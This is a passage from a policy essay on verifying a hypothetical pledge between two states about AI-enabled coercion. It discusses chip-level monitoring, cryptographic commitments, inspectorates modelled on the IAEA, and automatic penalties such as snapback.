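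### Uses that look the same from inside the chip

Even inspectors who could see every calculation on every chip in A could not always tell whether A was breaking its promise. Aarne and Petrie note that "maliciousness" usually depends on what someone does with the result of a computation, not on the computation itself. Their example is a model that searches software for weaknesses. A's engineers might use it to repair A's own power grid, or A's intelligence service might use it to attack B's, and the computation could be the same in both cases. A chip could not easily detect even whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs.

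The same is true of all four rules in the illustrative definition. An AI system that analyses B's trade might help A's exporters or help A choose which of B's industries to threaten. A model that writes a speech for A's ambassador could write the same words for a fake citizens' group. The two uses differ in who uses the text and whether they put their name on it.

Harack and colleagues are pessimistic about agreements on cyber weapons for a related reason. States can develop and store these weapons in secret, and victims often cannot find out who attacked them. The third rule therefore forbids A from disrupting B's systems, but not from having the means to do so.

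Technical checks could help B most with the second rule. B worries that A's supplier will keep the service running but secretly replace the model with a weaker one. Baker and colleagues explain that inspectors need only confirm that the outputs came from the promised model to catch a supplier running a cheaper one. They would not need to search for hidden data centres, because B's concern is the service it receives. B would still need the supplier to install the equipment for these checks, so it should ask for this before signing the contract.

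Equipment that can enforce rules as well as check them would be riskier for B. Aarne and Petrie describe chips that stop working unless a trusted body regularly renews their licence. If A controlled that body, it could shut down the chips B's ministries rely on by refusing to renew their licences. The monitoring system would then have given A the power that the pledge was supposed to restrain. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and B should insist on being one of them.

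### Openness and secrecy

Even an honest government may refuse inspections, because showing that it has not built a weapon may mean opening the laboratories where it keeps its most valuable secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a monitoring scheme might be reasonable for road traffic data but impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to check secret computations without revealing them. As A's computers work, they produce short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that each correspond to a particular piece of data without revealing it. Later, A loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. The computers there check that the data matches the codes, so A cannot substitute harmless data. They then run B's tests, which B can also keep secret. Only the results leave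 the building, and they could be as brief as "complied" or "did not comply".

Security features on some leading chips could already produce such codes. Alternatively, the parties could attach new devices to the network. Harack and colleagues think these might take only months to build and install, though the cost and difficulty of doing so on a large scale are uncertain. Building new features into the chips would take years. The scheme also assumes that inspectors have seen all the relevant hardware and keep watching it.

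A short answer protects A's secrets but makes disputes harder to settle. If the neutral data centre reports that A "did not comply", A will want to know why, and B may have to reveal its secret test to explain. If the parties allow longer reports, they risk leaking the information the scheme was meant to protect.

Most of the illustrative definition avoids this conflict because it covers A's dealings with B, not A's laboratories. A reveals no secrets by giving notice of a cut-off or putting its name on an advertisement. But the conflict does arise if B's grid fails and B asks for the records of A's cyber command, which A will almost certainly refuse to share whether or not it was responsible. In nuclear agreements, inspectors may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate is hiding a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could treat the refusal as a breach of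 procedure. A is very unlikely to accept such a rule for its spies, but it might accept one for its commercial suppliers.

### Who would decide that A had broken its promise

At present each government would decide for itself whether A had kept its promise. This arrangement requires no new institution and appeals to powerful states. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let the United States and China each verify the other's compliance independently. Both have large intelligence services for this, while B may have a few dozen cyber specialists, some of whom trained in A. If B concludes that A has broken its promise and A disagrees, other governments will have to choose between them, and most will have good reasons not to offend A.

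A joint commission would at least give the two sides a place to compare evidence. Baker and colleagues cite research on arms control that recommends a permanent commission of experts to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. Such a commission would handle honest mistakes, such as a supplier's faulty update, better than deliberate breaches, because if A and B have equal votes, it cannot find against A unless A agrees. The EU avoids this problem by letting a majority of its members decide whether an outsider has used coercion, but in a pledge between two states, neither can form a majority alone.

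Adding more great powers might not help B either. Scher and colleagues would put their agreement under an executive council initially made up of the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adjust when fewer states must approve the changes. But if A and its main rival sat on such a council and both had been bullying their neighbours, they could agree to overlook each other's conduct.

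An independent inspectorate would be fairer to B. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the agency's methods for what it might offer AI governance. The agency checks that a state's declarations are correct and complete. When its findings are ambiguous, it sometimes has the state's nuclear material counted again, which is slow and expensive but usually informative.

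Inspectors could count AI chips in much the same way, but threats can't be counted, so for the first and fourth rules an inspectorate would have to work more like a court, hearing witnesses and weighing documents. The inspectorate could still help B obtain evidence. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations and report them to an international body, as they do with nuclear technology. If a third country's agency had intercepted the order to cut B's power, it might be more willing to show the order to a neutral inspector than to publish it.

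The parties could also try to make the penalty automatic, so that it needs no decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran came close to this with its "snapback" mechanism. Any participant could notify the UN Security Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after a set period unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them suspended. A permanent member can normally use its veto to protect a friend from sanctions, but under snapback it could bring them back by vetoing that resolution.

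Snapback would appeal to B because A's friends could not block the penalty merely by doing nothing. But it was not fully automatic, because a government still had to make the accusation and the Council could still stop the process. Patell and Guest argue that a dominant state may find a way to use any procedure for halting the penalty, but that without one, a false alarm could be disastrous.

The second danger is serious in the invented example. Even under the narrow rule, 19 of the 49 accusations were false, so almost two in five automatic penalties would have punished A unjustly. Automatic penalties would also tempt others to manufacture evidence. A's rival could break into B's grid and leave code that looked like A's, which would trigger the penalty against A. A heavier penalty would give the rival more reason to forge evidence.

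A and B could reduce this risk by making only small penalties automatic, and only for facts that need little interpretation. Suppose the pledge required A's supplier to hand over its maintenance records within ten days of any blackout in B. If the records did not arrive, part of A's deposit would pass to B on the eleventh day, and nobody would have to decide whether A had caused the blackout. B would also have good reason to be suspicious, and the inspectorate could begin on the harder question of who had turned off the power.
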